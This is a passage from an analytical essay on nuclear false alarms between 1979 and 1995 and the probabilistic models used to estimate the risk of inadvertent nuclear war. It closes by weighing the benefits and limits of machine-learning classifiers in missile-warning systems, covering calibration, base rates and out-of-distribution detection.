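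The official reports disclosed the lesser alarms of 1979 and 1980 but gave each only a sentence or two. Neither Hart and Goldwater nor GAO mentions that SAC changed its readiness on 14 March or that the president's command plane began to move. Both facts come from Odom's memorandum, which the State Department has since published in its documentary history of American foreign policy. A reader who knew only the official lists would have thought that alarm was a dispute about a trajectory.

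Most of what historians know about the American alarms comes from records declassified later. The 2012 collection drew on requests to the Defense and State Departments and on papers that Sagan had donated. In November 2013 the Carter Library released a group of Odom's memoranda and Brown's long explanation of the November alarm. The National Security Archive published more records in 2020 and March 2022. The 2022 collection included a secret American–Soviet agreement of 1976 on urgent messages about nuclear incidents, which had apparently not been public until the library released it.

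The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, asked several agencies for records on the alarm of 3 June 1980, and most replied that they had none. The National Archives sent two batches, 38 pages in all, after about three years. The State Department's text of Odom's March memorandum was online by April 2024, and further releases could easily add to the list of known false alarms.

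### What the counts leave out

The largest known gap in the American record is equipment faults. NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980, and when the senators asked, its spokesmen could only estimate that a computer or communications device sent false information two or three times a year. That estimate relied on memory, and people remember dramatic faults best. The six-second alarm of 28 May might have been forgotten if the same part had not failed again within a week. If a similar fault had occurred in 1975 without a larger alarm after it, it would probably have left only a repair log.

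There are no conference counts for the Soviet Union. Its warning files are still closed, and the 1983 alarm is public only because a retired general chose to talk about it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Oko was a new system with known flaws, so it very likely produced more than one serious false alarm. But nobody outside the Russian military can estimate how many others there were, and the American figures can't be used as a guide because they come from different sensors, rules for calling a conference and record-keeping habits.

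The other nuclear states publish almost nothing about false alarms. They may have had fewer unreported ones than the Soviet Union, because several had no warning network as large as the American or Soviet ones and so had fewer chances to receive a false warning.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Some writers think the public record overstates the number of alarms. An essay on Warrior Maven, an American defence website, maintains that display conferences only establish whether and where someone has launched a missile. In nearly forty years of nuclear seminars, its author had met nobody who knew of a conference in which the president had to consider using a nuclear weapon. He was defending land-based missiles against William Perry, the former defence secretary, and his co-author Tom Collina, who wanted to scrap them, so both sides had a stake in the answer.

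He is right about the display conferences, and the figure of 1,152 "false alarms of nuclear attack" illustrates his complaint well. He is probably right about the president too. Hart and Goldwater found no missile attack conference up to October 1980, and Barrett and colleagues knew of none by 2013. But the essay also denies that any threat conference has ever taken place, which is wrong if that includes threat assessment conferences. What people at seminars had heard of is also weak evidence, because the alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed unknown for 32 years.

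Some accounts of genuine alarms are also exaggerated. Kimball, writing for an arms-control group, says American bomber and missile forces went on "full alert" in November 1979, but Brown's memorandum to Carter, which Odom forwarded, contradicts this. Gates told the story of the night call secondhand, in a memoir sixteen years later. Both memoirists and campaigners against nuclear weapons benefit from a frightening story. But these distortions mostly make known alarms sound worse rather than adding new ones, so they don't suggest that the list of serious American alarms is too long.

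### What can be inferred

American records show at least three threat assessment conferences in the first half of 1978 and at least four more from January 1979 to June 1980. That makes at least seven in two and a half years, or nearly three a year. Odom said in October 1979 that the lowest level of alert reached him two or three times a year, which agrees with this rate. But he is also the only source for the 1978 figure, so the agreement proves little.

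If that rate had continued from 1979 to 1995, there would have been nearly fifty such conferences. At Barrett and colleagues' maximum of two a year, there would have been at most 34. Both figures are little better than guesses. A newer radar replaced the one at Mount Hebo, NORAD added its checks on outgoing messages, and Blair believed that the failures after 1980 no longer triggered alert measures. All of this should have lowered the rate, but the published numbers end too early to show by how much.

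A reliable total for both countries would also need Soviet and Russian figures, and two famous alarms more than eleven years apart are too few to estimate a rate.

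## How close the alarms came to a launch

None of the alarms between 1979 and 1995 led to a missile launch, but some may have come closer than others. An alarm could be close to a launch because it had passed most of the steps that lead to one, or because the remaining steps would have been easy to pass. There is fairly good evidence of how far the American alarms went, and less for the two Russian ones. Most of the disagreement is about what would have happened if the alarms had gone further, which is a matter of judgement.

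### From alarm to launch

A launch in response to a false alarm takes about seven steps. A sensor reports missiles, an operator assesses the report, officers confer, forces take survival measures, the leader learns of the alarm, the leader orders a launch, and crews carry it out. The sequence can vary. In June 1980, SAC's crews were heading to their bombers before the NMCC had called a conference.

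| Step | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 | 25 January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor report | None (test data) | None (faulty circuit) | Yes, from a satellite | Yes, from radar |
| Operator's assessment | False, in under six minutes | False, in two to three minutes | False, in under five minutes by Petrov's account | Harmless, after about eight minutes |
| Conference | Threat assessment conference | Threat assessment conference | None documented | Disputed: Yeltsin said he spoke to his generals |
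| Survival measures | Fighters and the president's command plane took off; what bomber crews did is disputed | Bomber crews started engines; Pacific Command's plane took off | None documented | Disputed |
| Leader informed during the alarm | No | No record of it | No evidence of it | Disputed |
| Leader's order to launch | None | None | None | None |
| Launch | None | None | None | None |

The American entries come mainly from official records of the time. The Soviet entries for 1983 come from participants' memories. In those entries, "none documented" may only mean that the Soviet files are closed.

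In *Appendix and Supplement*, which accompanies their model of nuclear risk, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) match the Soviet and Russian alarms to American equivalents. They treat the 1983 alarm as roughly a threat assessment conference that went no higher, and the 1995 alarm as roughly a missile attack conference at which the leaders decided not to retaliate. Both ratings are probably one level too high. By their own account, a threat assessment conference usually meant that a second kind of sensor had confirmed the report, and Petrov had only one kind. No witness has described Yeltsin being asked for a decision in 1995. Podvig wrote in 2002 that Oko had "almost generated a serious false alarm" in 1983, which suggests that he thought the alarm had not gone far.

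An alarm that passes more steps toward a launch is also not always more dangerous. A president who learns of a single rocket flying away from his country has little reason to order a launch. The 1983 alarm probably stopped at an earlier step, but for a quarter of an hour nobody had an independent sensor that could show it was false.

### If Petrov had confirmed the attack

*Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) states that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but the computer had probably already sent it. If Petrov had confirmed the alert, he would have added the opinion of an officer who knew the software well, which might have had some influence on the early-warning command post and the General Staff.

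Those officers would then have had to decide whether to involve the political leadership. According to a Russian study quoted by Barrett and colleagues, the satellite signal played a significant role in normal times in activating Kazbek, the communication system for the leaders' orders. Activating it would have connected people without issuing any orders. Kazbek's portable terminal, the Cheget, was probably not in service yet, and Andropov was seriously ill.

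Estimates from the 1980s, which Barrett and colleagues reuse, give a Soviet leader about 16 minutes to decide on a response to American ICBMs if he acted on one kind of sensor. If he waited for a second kind, he would have had about 11 minutes, with a range from 2 to 20. Waiting for the radars would therefore have taken about five minutes, and they would have shown no warheads.

The Soviet Union had little to gain by launching sooner, since most of its missile force would have survived five warheads. Waiting would have looked dangerous only to a leader who thought the missiles were aimed at him and that nobody could order retaliation after his death. Soviet leaders did have that fear, and it was a large part of the reason they built Perimeter, the system often called the "dead hand". The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic, with a few officers in a deep bunker able to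 launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. But Perimeter went on duty only in the mid-1980s, so it could not have reassured anyone during the alarm in September 1983.

Podvig and Blair disagree about whether the leaders would also have waited for explosions, and the orders in force in 1983 that would help settle this are not public. Even if Blair was right that launch on warning had become central to Soviet strategy, the leaders seem unlikely to have launched that night on a warning of five missiles without waiting for radar.

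A confirmation would more probably have led the Soviet Union to put some forces on higher alert, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down the Korean airliner. That alert could itself have been dangerous. The argument for waiting also depends on where the missiles appeared to come from. If a submarine close to the Soviet coast had fired them, the same estimates give the leaders almost no time to decide, so they could not have waited for a second sensor and still launched before the missiles hit.

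### When an alarm meets a crisis

Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 the United States had "in no way" been "close to unleashing nuclear war". They argued that people had judged the false data correctly, which is convincing for those two days. But their argument does not address what the same people would have done in worse conditions, which worried Sagan and Blair.

According to Blair, in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning what the government already believed about the other side's intentions. Positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. This rule would have made a severe crisis more dangerous, because strategic intelligence would already be positive and one sensor would be enough to justify that assessment.

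If satellites and radar each err independently once in 1,000 trials, requiring both to confirm an attack gives one false confirmation in a million trials. Accepting a warning from either one, as in a crisis, would raise the rate to about two in 1,000, or 2,000 times as high. The United States would therefore have had the least protection against sensor errors during a crisis, when its leaders were most inclined to believe a false alarm.

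This rule would have made little difference to the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, because neither kind of sensor had reported anything. It could have mattered on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast reported a submarine missile with high confidence. In a crisis, that report combined with the political situation would have met Blair's condition, and the "high" assessment would have brought Carter into the call. He would have had at most four or five minutes before the predicted impact, and the alarm might well have been recognized as false before he decided anything.

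Sagan also worried about a false alarm coinciding with a Soviet missile test, because the sensor displays would no longer be blank and officers would have less reason to doubt the computers. NORAD held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. If each lasted 3.5 minutes, a typical value in Barrett and colleagues' model, a rough calculation puts the chance that a six-minute false alarm would overlap with one of them at about one in 700. The two reports would also have had to look like parts of the same attack. But the calculation assumes that the events are independent. In a crisis both countries move forces and watch each other more closely, so more ambiguous reports would probably arrive at once.

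False warnings, some involving NORAD, occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and remained virtually unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive. So a false warning in a crisis does not automatically lead to war. But the warning network was less integrated in 1962, and the Archive summarises Blair's view that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launch under attack became part of American war planning. Until then, he argued, commanders had relied on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already landed.

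The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) cites the same concern in arguing against keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. A crisis adds time pressure and gives people more chances to misunderstand each other. If missiles are on high alert, a mistaken decision to launch them can take effect at once.

### How precautions can alarm the other side

Measures taken to survive an attack can look to the other side like preparations for one. The other side can detect bombers and command aircraft in the air more easily than bombers on the ground with their engines running, which are hard to see from another continent.

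The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes how a false alarm could escalate. One country raises its readiness while it checks the alarm. The other country detects this and responds, and its response seems to confirm the original alarm.

One side can mistake a reaction to its own actions for evidence that the other side is planning an attack. Suppose an American officer puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000, then learns that Soviet forces have gone on alert. If an alert were 50 times as likely before an attack as at other times, the odds would rise to 1 to 20. But if the Soviet forces were reacting to American aircraft taking off, they would have gone on alert whether or not they planned to attack, so the news should barely change the odds. To recognize this, the officer would have to find out within minutes what the Soviet Union had detected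 and why it had responded.

According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon after the June alarms whether Soviet duty officers who saw an American alert on their own warning systems might set off a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, but hoped that the Soviet system was as secure as the American one. Hart and Goldwater's assurance did not cover this risk, because they had investigated only the American side.

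Some analysts have treated the spiral as more automatic than it would have been. Marsh describes a model by Bereanu in which the American and Soviet warning and launch systems formed one machine, so that an alarm in one part triggered the next until both sides had fired. She objected that people stood between the parts. Even the longest of the 1979 and 1980 alarms lasted little more than half an hour, which left little time for the Soviet Union to detect an alert and respond, and for Washington to notice the response. Most of the fighters launched in November 1979 were back on the ground long before a spiral could have developed. A spiral is a more serious danger in a crisis, when forces stay on alert for days and each side is already looking for signs of attack.

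Warning officials still have to choose between speed and certainty. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, reports that US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, accepts possible false warnings in its regional missile-warning doctrine to gain more time to alert forces. That is sensible for troops who only need to take cover, but riskier if the alert involves movements that an opponent could mistake for an attack.

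### Luck and safeguards

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani examined 13 cases since 1962 and concluded that the risk of nuclear use was higher than most people had thought. They gave much of the credit for the outcomes to individuals who used their own judgement, sometimes against their instructions. Pelopidas has since argued that officials and scholars underestimate luck and too readily treat a good outcome as proof that somebody was in control. Kimball also says that "we were lucky".

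Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, took the opposite view in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), arguing that most supposed close calls were not so close, and that prudent leaders and sound procedures explain the absence of nuclear war better than luck does. Podvig similarly told Russia Matters that he could "see no way" for the 1995 Russian alarm to have led to a launch, though he thought there had been far more serious incidents during the Cold War.

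Chatham House's emphasis on people who departed from instructions does not fit these four alarms very well. Petrov is the only one who might have done so. The American officers used the sensor feeds and conference calls provided for checking alarms, and the Russian crews in 1995 followed the rocket until they could tell where it was going, as radar crews are supposed to do.

Luck played a part each time, whether or not anyone disobeyed, because the outcome depended partly on something nobody had arranged. In June 1980 the faulty chip happened to send different missile counts to different command posts. In 1983 the sunlight happened to produce only five apparent missiles. The Norwegian rocket flew in 1995, when relations between Russia and the West were fairly good.

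In June 1980, the posts happened to receive different numbers, which made the alarm easier to dismiss. This luck was probably not what prevented a launch, because even if every post had received the same numbers, the sensors would still have contradicted them, as they did in November 1979.

The same test gives a more worrying result for 1983. If the satellite had reported 500 missiles, Petrov would have lost his best argument. The report would have looked like the massive attack the Soviet system was built to detect, and waiting would have put most of the country's land-based missiles at risk. The radars would still have contradicted the report after about 15 minutes, if the leaders had waited for them. A small change in the false data could have increased the danger more in this alarm than in the other three.

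Every alarm ended before a leader had to decide whether to launch, with the possible exception of 1995, so nearly all the evidence is about duty officers rather than presidents. Nobody knows how a leader would behave after several officers had told him, wrongly, that an attack was under way. Tertrais may be right that he would be cautious, but the false alarms are weak evidence for this.

### A model of alarms that last too long

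Some researchers have tried to replace these judgements with probabilities. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated the chance that a false alarm during a crisis would still be unresolved when the time to respond ran out. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, since otherwise there would be almost no time for a decision. Using NORAD's false-alarm figures, they concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

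The model compares the time officers need to resolve an alarm with the time available for a decision. Barrett and colleagues later adapted the model, assuming that resolution times follow an exponential distribution. If the average resolution time is *y* minutes, the chance that an alarm remains unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where e is about 2.718. Their most likely value for *y*, based partly on Wallace and colleagues, is 3.5 minutes.

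The result depends heavily on where the missiles seem to come from. Under launch on warning, an American president would have about 20 minutes to respond to ICBMs and a little over three minutes to respond to submarine missiles, according to Barrett and colleagues' figures. About 0.3 per cent of alarms would last longer than 20 minutes, and about 40 per cent longer than three and a quarter. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, NORAD would hold about 12 conferences on possible threats during a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one would outlast the time available to respond would be about 4 per cent if they all concerned ICBMs, and about 99 per cent if they all concerned submarine missiles. The 50 per cent that Wallace and colleagues found lies between these extremes, and a different mix of alarms could raise or lower it substantially.

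A larger problem is the assumption that an unresolved alarm leads to a launch. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for assuming this, and the events of June 1980 support her criticism. False missiles kept appearing for much of half an hour, but officers stopped believing in them after two or three minutes. An alarm can continue, and its cause can remain unexplained, even when no one thinks it might be an attack.

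Wallace did not expect a machine or a rogue officer to start a war. He told Peace Magazine that there were "just too many locks on the system" for an unauthorised launch to grow into a full exchange. His model is about leaders with the authority to launch who run out of time. It estimates the chance of a dangerous alarm during a crisis, but not how often such crises occur.

### A model of the yearly risk

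Barrett and colleagues added the frequency of crises and a probability that the leader decides not to launch. They studied inadvertent nuclear war, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. They used a fault tree, a method from nuclear-plant safety that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In calm times, an alarm must reach the level of a threat assessment conference, officers must raise it to an attack conference, and the leader must order a launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of such alarms by the probabilities of the other two events. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm that nobody resolves in time can also start the sequence. The model then adds up the routes to war, including one that begins with a terrorist nuclear attack.

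Because many inputs are uncertain, the model gives each a range and draws from these ranges 10,000 times.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Mainly the Cuban crisis, one in 50 years |
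| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban crisis |
| Share of alarms that look like ICBMs | Anything from 0 to 100% | A guess |
| Chance that a leader launches, in calm times | 33% on average | One case, January 1995 |
| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | 50% on average | A guess |

The model uses the American alarm rates for Russia as well, and holds them constant from the 1970s onward. The median estimate was a 0.9 per cent chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, and the mean was 2 per cent. Both figures are very uncertain, since the middle 90 per cent of the results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. On the assumption that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean fell to about 1 per cent.

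That last result implies that about half the risk comes from crises, although in the model they take up only about half a day a year on average. This agrees with Sagan and Blair but does not independently support them, because the model assumes that warning rules loosen in a crisis and that leaders are then more ready to launch.

The chance that a leader launches is the weakest input. Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. After *n* alarms at this level without a launch, the average falls to 1/(*n* + 2). They counted one such alarm, caused by the Norwegian rocket, so the average became 1/3. They found no applicable case during a crisis, so they left the average for crises at 1/2.

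A simplified calculation shows how much the yearly risk of a launch depends on this number. If a false alarm reaches an American or Russian leader as an apparent attack once in 40 years, or 0.025 times a year, and the chance of a launch each time is 1/3, the yearly risk is about 0.8 per cent. The table keeps the rate of alarms the same and changes only the chance of a launch.

| Chance that the leader launches | Yearly risk | Chance of war within 40 years |
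|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.25% | 39% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.83% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.025% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025% | 0.1% |

Someone who agrees with Pry that January 1995 was the most dangerous moment of the missile age might choose one of the upper rows. Podvig would presumably choose the bottom row or something lower. The model cannot show which of them is right, because the choice of row is an input to it.

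Oddly, the method would also make leaders appear more dangerous if an alarm proved less serious. If Podvig is right and the alarm never reached Yeltsin, no case would be left to count, and the estimated chance of a launch would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, although alarms that reach a leader would also be rarer. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect elsewhere in the model, where fewer past alarms increase the estimated chance that officers will raise the next one to the highest level.

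Other estimates are similar. Barrett and colleagues report that Hellman, an engineer who applies risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, put the risk of a US–Russian nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, calculated a chance of more than 50 per cent over 66 years, or slightly over 1 per cent a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and all the estimates rest on inference, since such a war has never happened.

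The years without a war do not narrow the range much either. If the risk had been 2 per cent a year from 1975 to 2012, the chance of avoiding war for all 37 years would have been 47 per cent. At 0.01 per cent a year, it would have been over 99 per cent. The absence of war therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Barrett and colleagues calculate that it would count strongly against a yearly risk above 8 per cent, but few people believed the risk was that high.

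The model is more useful for comparing precautions, because the unknown chance of a launch applies both before and after a change and largely cancels out. In the model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. The size of that benefit still depends on a guess about how many alarms would look like submarine attacks. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time roughly halved the risk, but this follows almost directly from the model's assumption that forces off alert would not respond to a false alarm at all.

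## What machine learning could do in a warning system

A machine-learning program learns its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Missile warning relied on automation long before such programs were usable. In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) traces this automation to the air-defence computers of the 1950s and calls the signature-matching of the Defense Support Program satellites a precursor to pattern recognition.

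Machine learning could classify the signals from one sensor, combine several sensors' data into a single assessment, or summarise that assessment for officers. A mistake in classifying one satellite's signals does limited damage if radar data can still reveal it, but a mistake in the combining program reaches every post that relies on the result, as the faults in NORAD's shared computers did. A summary can mislead even when the assessment is correct, for instance by leaving out that one radar has detected nothing.

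Hays cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning about automation that leaves too little time to think. The incident is at least as good a warning about how people take in information. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

### From examples to a score

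To train a classifier, engineers collect past signals and label each one, such as "missile" or "not missile". They also choose features that describe a signal, such as its speed or altitude. A hypothetical classifier for satellite data might use only *t*, the number of minutes a bright spot stays visible, and *v*, its apparent speed in kilometres per second. It calculates *z* = 2*t* + 3*v* − 8, then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

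| Signal | *t* | *v* | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit cloud | 1 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| Aircraft on afterburner | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Rocket | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |

The numbers 2, 3 and −8 are the classifier's weights, and training means finding good values for them. The program starts with arbitrary weights, scores every example and adds up a penalty for its errors. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label. The rocket's score of 0.88 adds only 0.13 to the total, but a real missile with a score of 0.01 would add 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats this many times. A large classifier may have millions of weights, but it is usually trained in much the same way.

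Somebody still has to choose the threshold. At 0.5 only the rocket would trigger an alarm, and at 0.3 the aircraft would too. Training cannot settle the choice, because the right threshold depends on how much worse a missed missile is than a false alarm.

A classifier's score is a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten of the signals it scores at 0.9 really are missiles. Calibration depends on the mix of signals. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the US Space Force, reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real event in its satellite data. These false alarms are series of detections, called tracks, that look as if they might be a missile. Operators dismiss nearly all of them without calling a conference.

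If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the track is a missile. In operation, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the same score means odds of 9 to 1,200, or about one chance in 134. Engineers can correct for this because they can count launches. For a program that scored the chance of an attack, they would have to guess the correction because they have no attacks to count.

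### No attack to learn from

No country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so the training examples of an attack have to come from test launches, space launches, conventional missiles fired in wars, and simulations. These are good substitutes for recognising a single plume, since a rocket motor burns much the same way in a test as in a war.

Test launches are poor substitutes for an attack as a whole. Countries mostly test missiles one or a few at a time, from known ranges, and often announce the launches beforehand. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles from operational silos, along with jamming or strikes on the satellites themselves. Simulations can include such attacks, but only as their designers expect them to happen. Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens* describes a Space Force laboratory that begins by training AI systems on synthetic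 data, which is a reasonable start for many military tasks. But a classifier may learn quirks of the simulator, such as plumes that are a little too smooth, and still do very well on simulated tests.

Useful examples of harmless signals are scarce, because engineers have plenty of ordinary reflections and aircraft but few cases that fooled experienced officers. A system may also fail to recognise new weapons until engineers add them to its training scenarios. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the Space Force's software for false tracks, told C4ISRNET, a defence-technology news site, that his team has to do this for other countries' new or modified weapons.

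Later stages of the warning chain provide fewer examples for training a program. Satellites produce thousands of tracks a month, but satellites and radars have jointly observed many fewer launches, mostly tests and space flights, and never a nuclear attack. A program that judged whether a launch was an attack would therefore have no real attack to learn from, and nobody could measure how often it would miss one.

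### Signals unlike the training data

An input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that detect gaps in their own knowledge, explains that a classifier may be confidently wrong about such an input. Suppose the training examples for the invented classifier above included no satellites, and sunlight glints for ten seconds off one that crosses the view at 7 km a second. Then *z* is about 13.3 and the score is above 0.99999, which is higher than the score for the real rocket. This happens because the classifier learned to associate speed with missiles, and the satellite is faster than anything it has scored before.

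One remedy is a second program that flags unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Even when a detector has a high AUROC, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. Sodders reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, so the detector would flag about 325 familiar events, or eleven a day. If one event a month was unfamiliar, only about one flag in 340 would be correct, and operators would soon be tempted to ignore the flags. According to the thesis, the area under the precision-recall curve is a more informative measure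 when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

Recent tests suggest that no detector works equally well on every kind of anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft landing. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A stuck actuator was easiest to detect with a method that measures how unusual the lander's state is, while another method was best at detecting changes in how the lander moved, though with some delay. Delayed observations were hard to interpret. A simulated lander is very different from a warning satellite, but the variation matters because engineers cannot know in advance what kind of anomaly the next false alarm will involve.

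*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a related skill, predicting how accurate a model will be on data that differs from its training data. It covered ten prediction methods, 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some differences, such as artificial corruption of the data, but not for all the complicated ones that occur in the real world. Testers might therefore certify a warning classifier using old recordings with artificial noise added, and predict its performance under noise quite well, without learning much about how it would perform during an attack.

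### What one alarm is worth

The base rate of real attacks limits how reliable even a very good classifier's alarms can be. By Bayes' rule, if real attacks set off alarms at a rate *a* and false alarms occur at a rate *f*, the chance that an alarm is real is *a*/(*a* + *f*).

If an attack came once every 1,000 years on average, the system was certain to detect it, and there were 78 serious false alarms a year, the chance that any one alarm was real would be 0.001/(0.001 + 78), or about 1 in 78,000. These assumptions are illustrative, and 78 is the number of conferences on possible threats that NORAD held in 1979.

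If machine learning cut false alarms tenfold, to 7.8 a year, the chance that any given alarm was real would rise to about 1 in 7,800. An officer facing an alarm should still be almost certain that it is false, but the number of occasions on which somebody could make a terrible mistake would fall from 78 a year to about eight.

That benefit depends on officers staying just as sceptical. Suppose they wrongly accepted one false alarm in 10,000 under the old system. If rarer alarms and a more impressive computer led them to accept one in 1,000, they would be fooled as often as before, 0.0078 times a year.

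A crisis changes the calculation more than the software does. At 78 a year, a 30-day crisis would bring 6.4 false alarms on average.

| Chance of an attack | 78 false alarms a year | 7.8 false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 1% during a 30-day crisis | 1 in 640 | 1 in 65 |
| 10% during a 30-day crisis | 1 in 65 | 1 in 7 |

A 1 per cent risk during the crisis raises the chance that an alarm is real about 120-fold. A classifier that uses only plume data cannot account for the crisis, so officers have to make that adjustment themselves. If the combining program also uses intelligence reports, its score may already include the adjustment. An officer who does not know this might adjust again and turn a 1 in 640 chance into about 1 in 6. Officers would therefore need to know what information went into a confidence score.

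By the same arithmetic, a classifier would be hard to rely on for confirmation. To raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 78,000 to even odds, a positive result would have to be 78,000 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. Even if the classifier recognised every attack, it could wrongly confirm no more than one false alarm in 78,000. To be 95 per cent confident of this from experience alone, testers would have to run it on about 234,000 serious false alarms without a mistake, which would take 3,000 years at 78 a year. Testers can collect ordinary tracks much faster, which is another reason machine learning suits the sensor level best.

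### Workload and time

The strongest argument for using machine learning in a warning system is that it can do routine work well. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using it to screen out false tracks, compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, and spot unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Spotting faults looks especially promising because the program needs no examples of attacks. It can learn from records of how healthy equipment behaves, and engineers have years of them.

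War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, if governments allow for the strengths and limits of both people and machines. This is plausible, since a country that trusts its sensors and expects its forces to survive has less reason to act on a doubtful report. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, also lists better strategic warning among AI's effects, but it expects new vulnerabilities too.

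Faster processing could give officers more time to think, or it could lead commanders to expect a faster answer. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) warns that pressure for faster reactions may increase the risk of miscalculation. Its summary adds that an opaque recommendation from a decision-support system can bias a decision-maker towards acting. The summary is about military AI outside nuclear weapon systems, but an officer reading an unexplained "high confidence" on a warning display would be in much the same position.

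Hays cites a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn on the risks of automation and escalation. He recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, and he also wants independent audits and systems that can explain their assessments. Explanations would help most when a system combines data from several sensors, because an officer needs to see which sensors agree and which have detected nothing. Agahi points out that a detection system may lack political context when someone has to decide whether a launch is a threat, and explanations would not supply that context.

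### American systems in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented American project is the false-track software that Northrop Grumman is working on with a $5.4 million budget from the Space Force. According to Sodders, it assesses dozens of features of each track in real time, and in a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At 1,200 false tracks for every real one, that would still leave 240 false tracks per real one.

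The program missed no real events in the study, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If the study had the same mix of tracks as normal operations, it included only about 83 real events, and a program that discarded one real event in 30 would still have a 6 per cent chance of missing none of them. The study may well have included more. The published ratio is also puzzling, because it implies only about five real events among 6,500 potential events a month, fewer than the monthly average of space launches alone in 2023. The ratio may cover only certain satellites or kinds of track.

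Accounts also differ on what the software does with a track it rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators receive, while Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would still show operators a doubtful track and let them decide. Showing every track saves operators less work, but it lets them catch the program's mistakes.

The Space Force expected to accept the software for use by March 2025. Reim also reported that it would enter service that year at the ground stations for the current infrared satellites (*New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*). Neither the Space Force nor the company seems to have announced that it did, and Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes its benefits as conditional on success. It is therefore best described as developed and possibly in use. The Space Force has accepted other new missile-warning software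 (U.S. Space Force, *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*), but that software does not necessarily use machine learning.

Programs that combine sensors are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was asking companies for one that would merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that it should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to analysts or feed "automated workflows", so the request does not specify how much a person would check.

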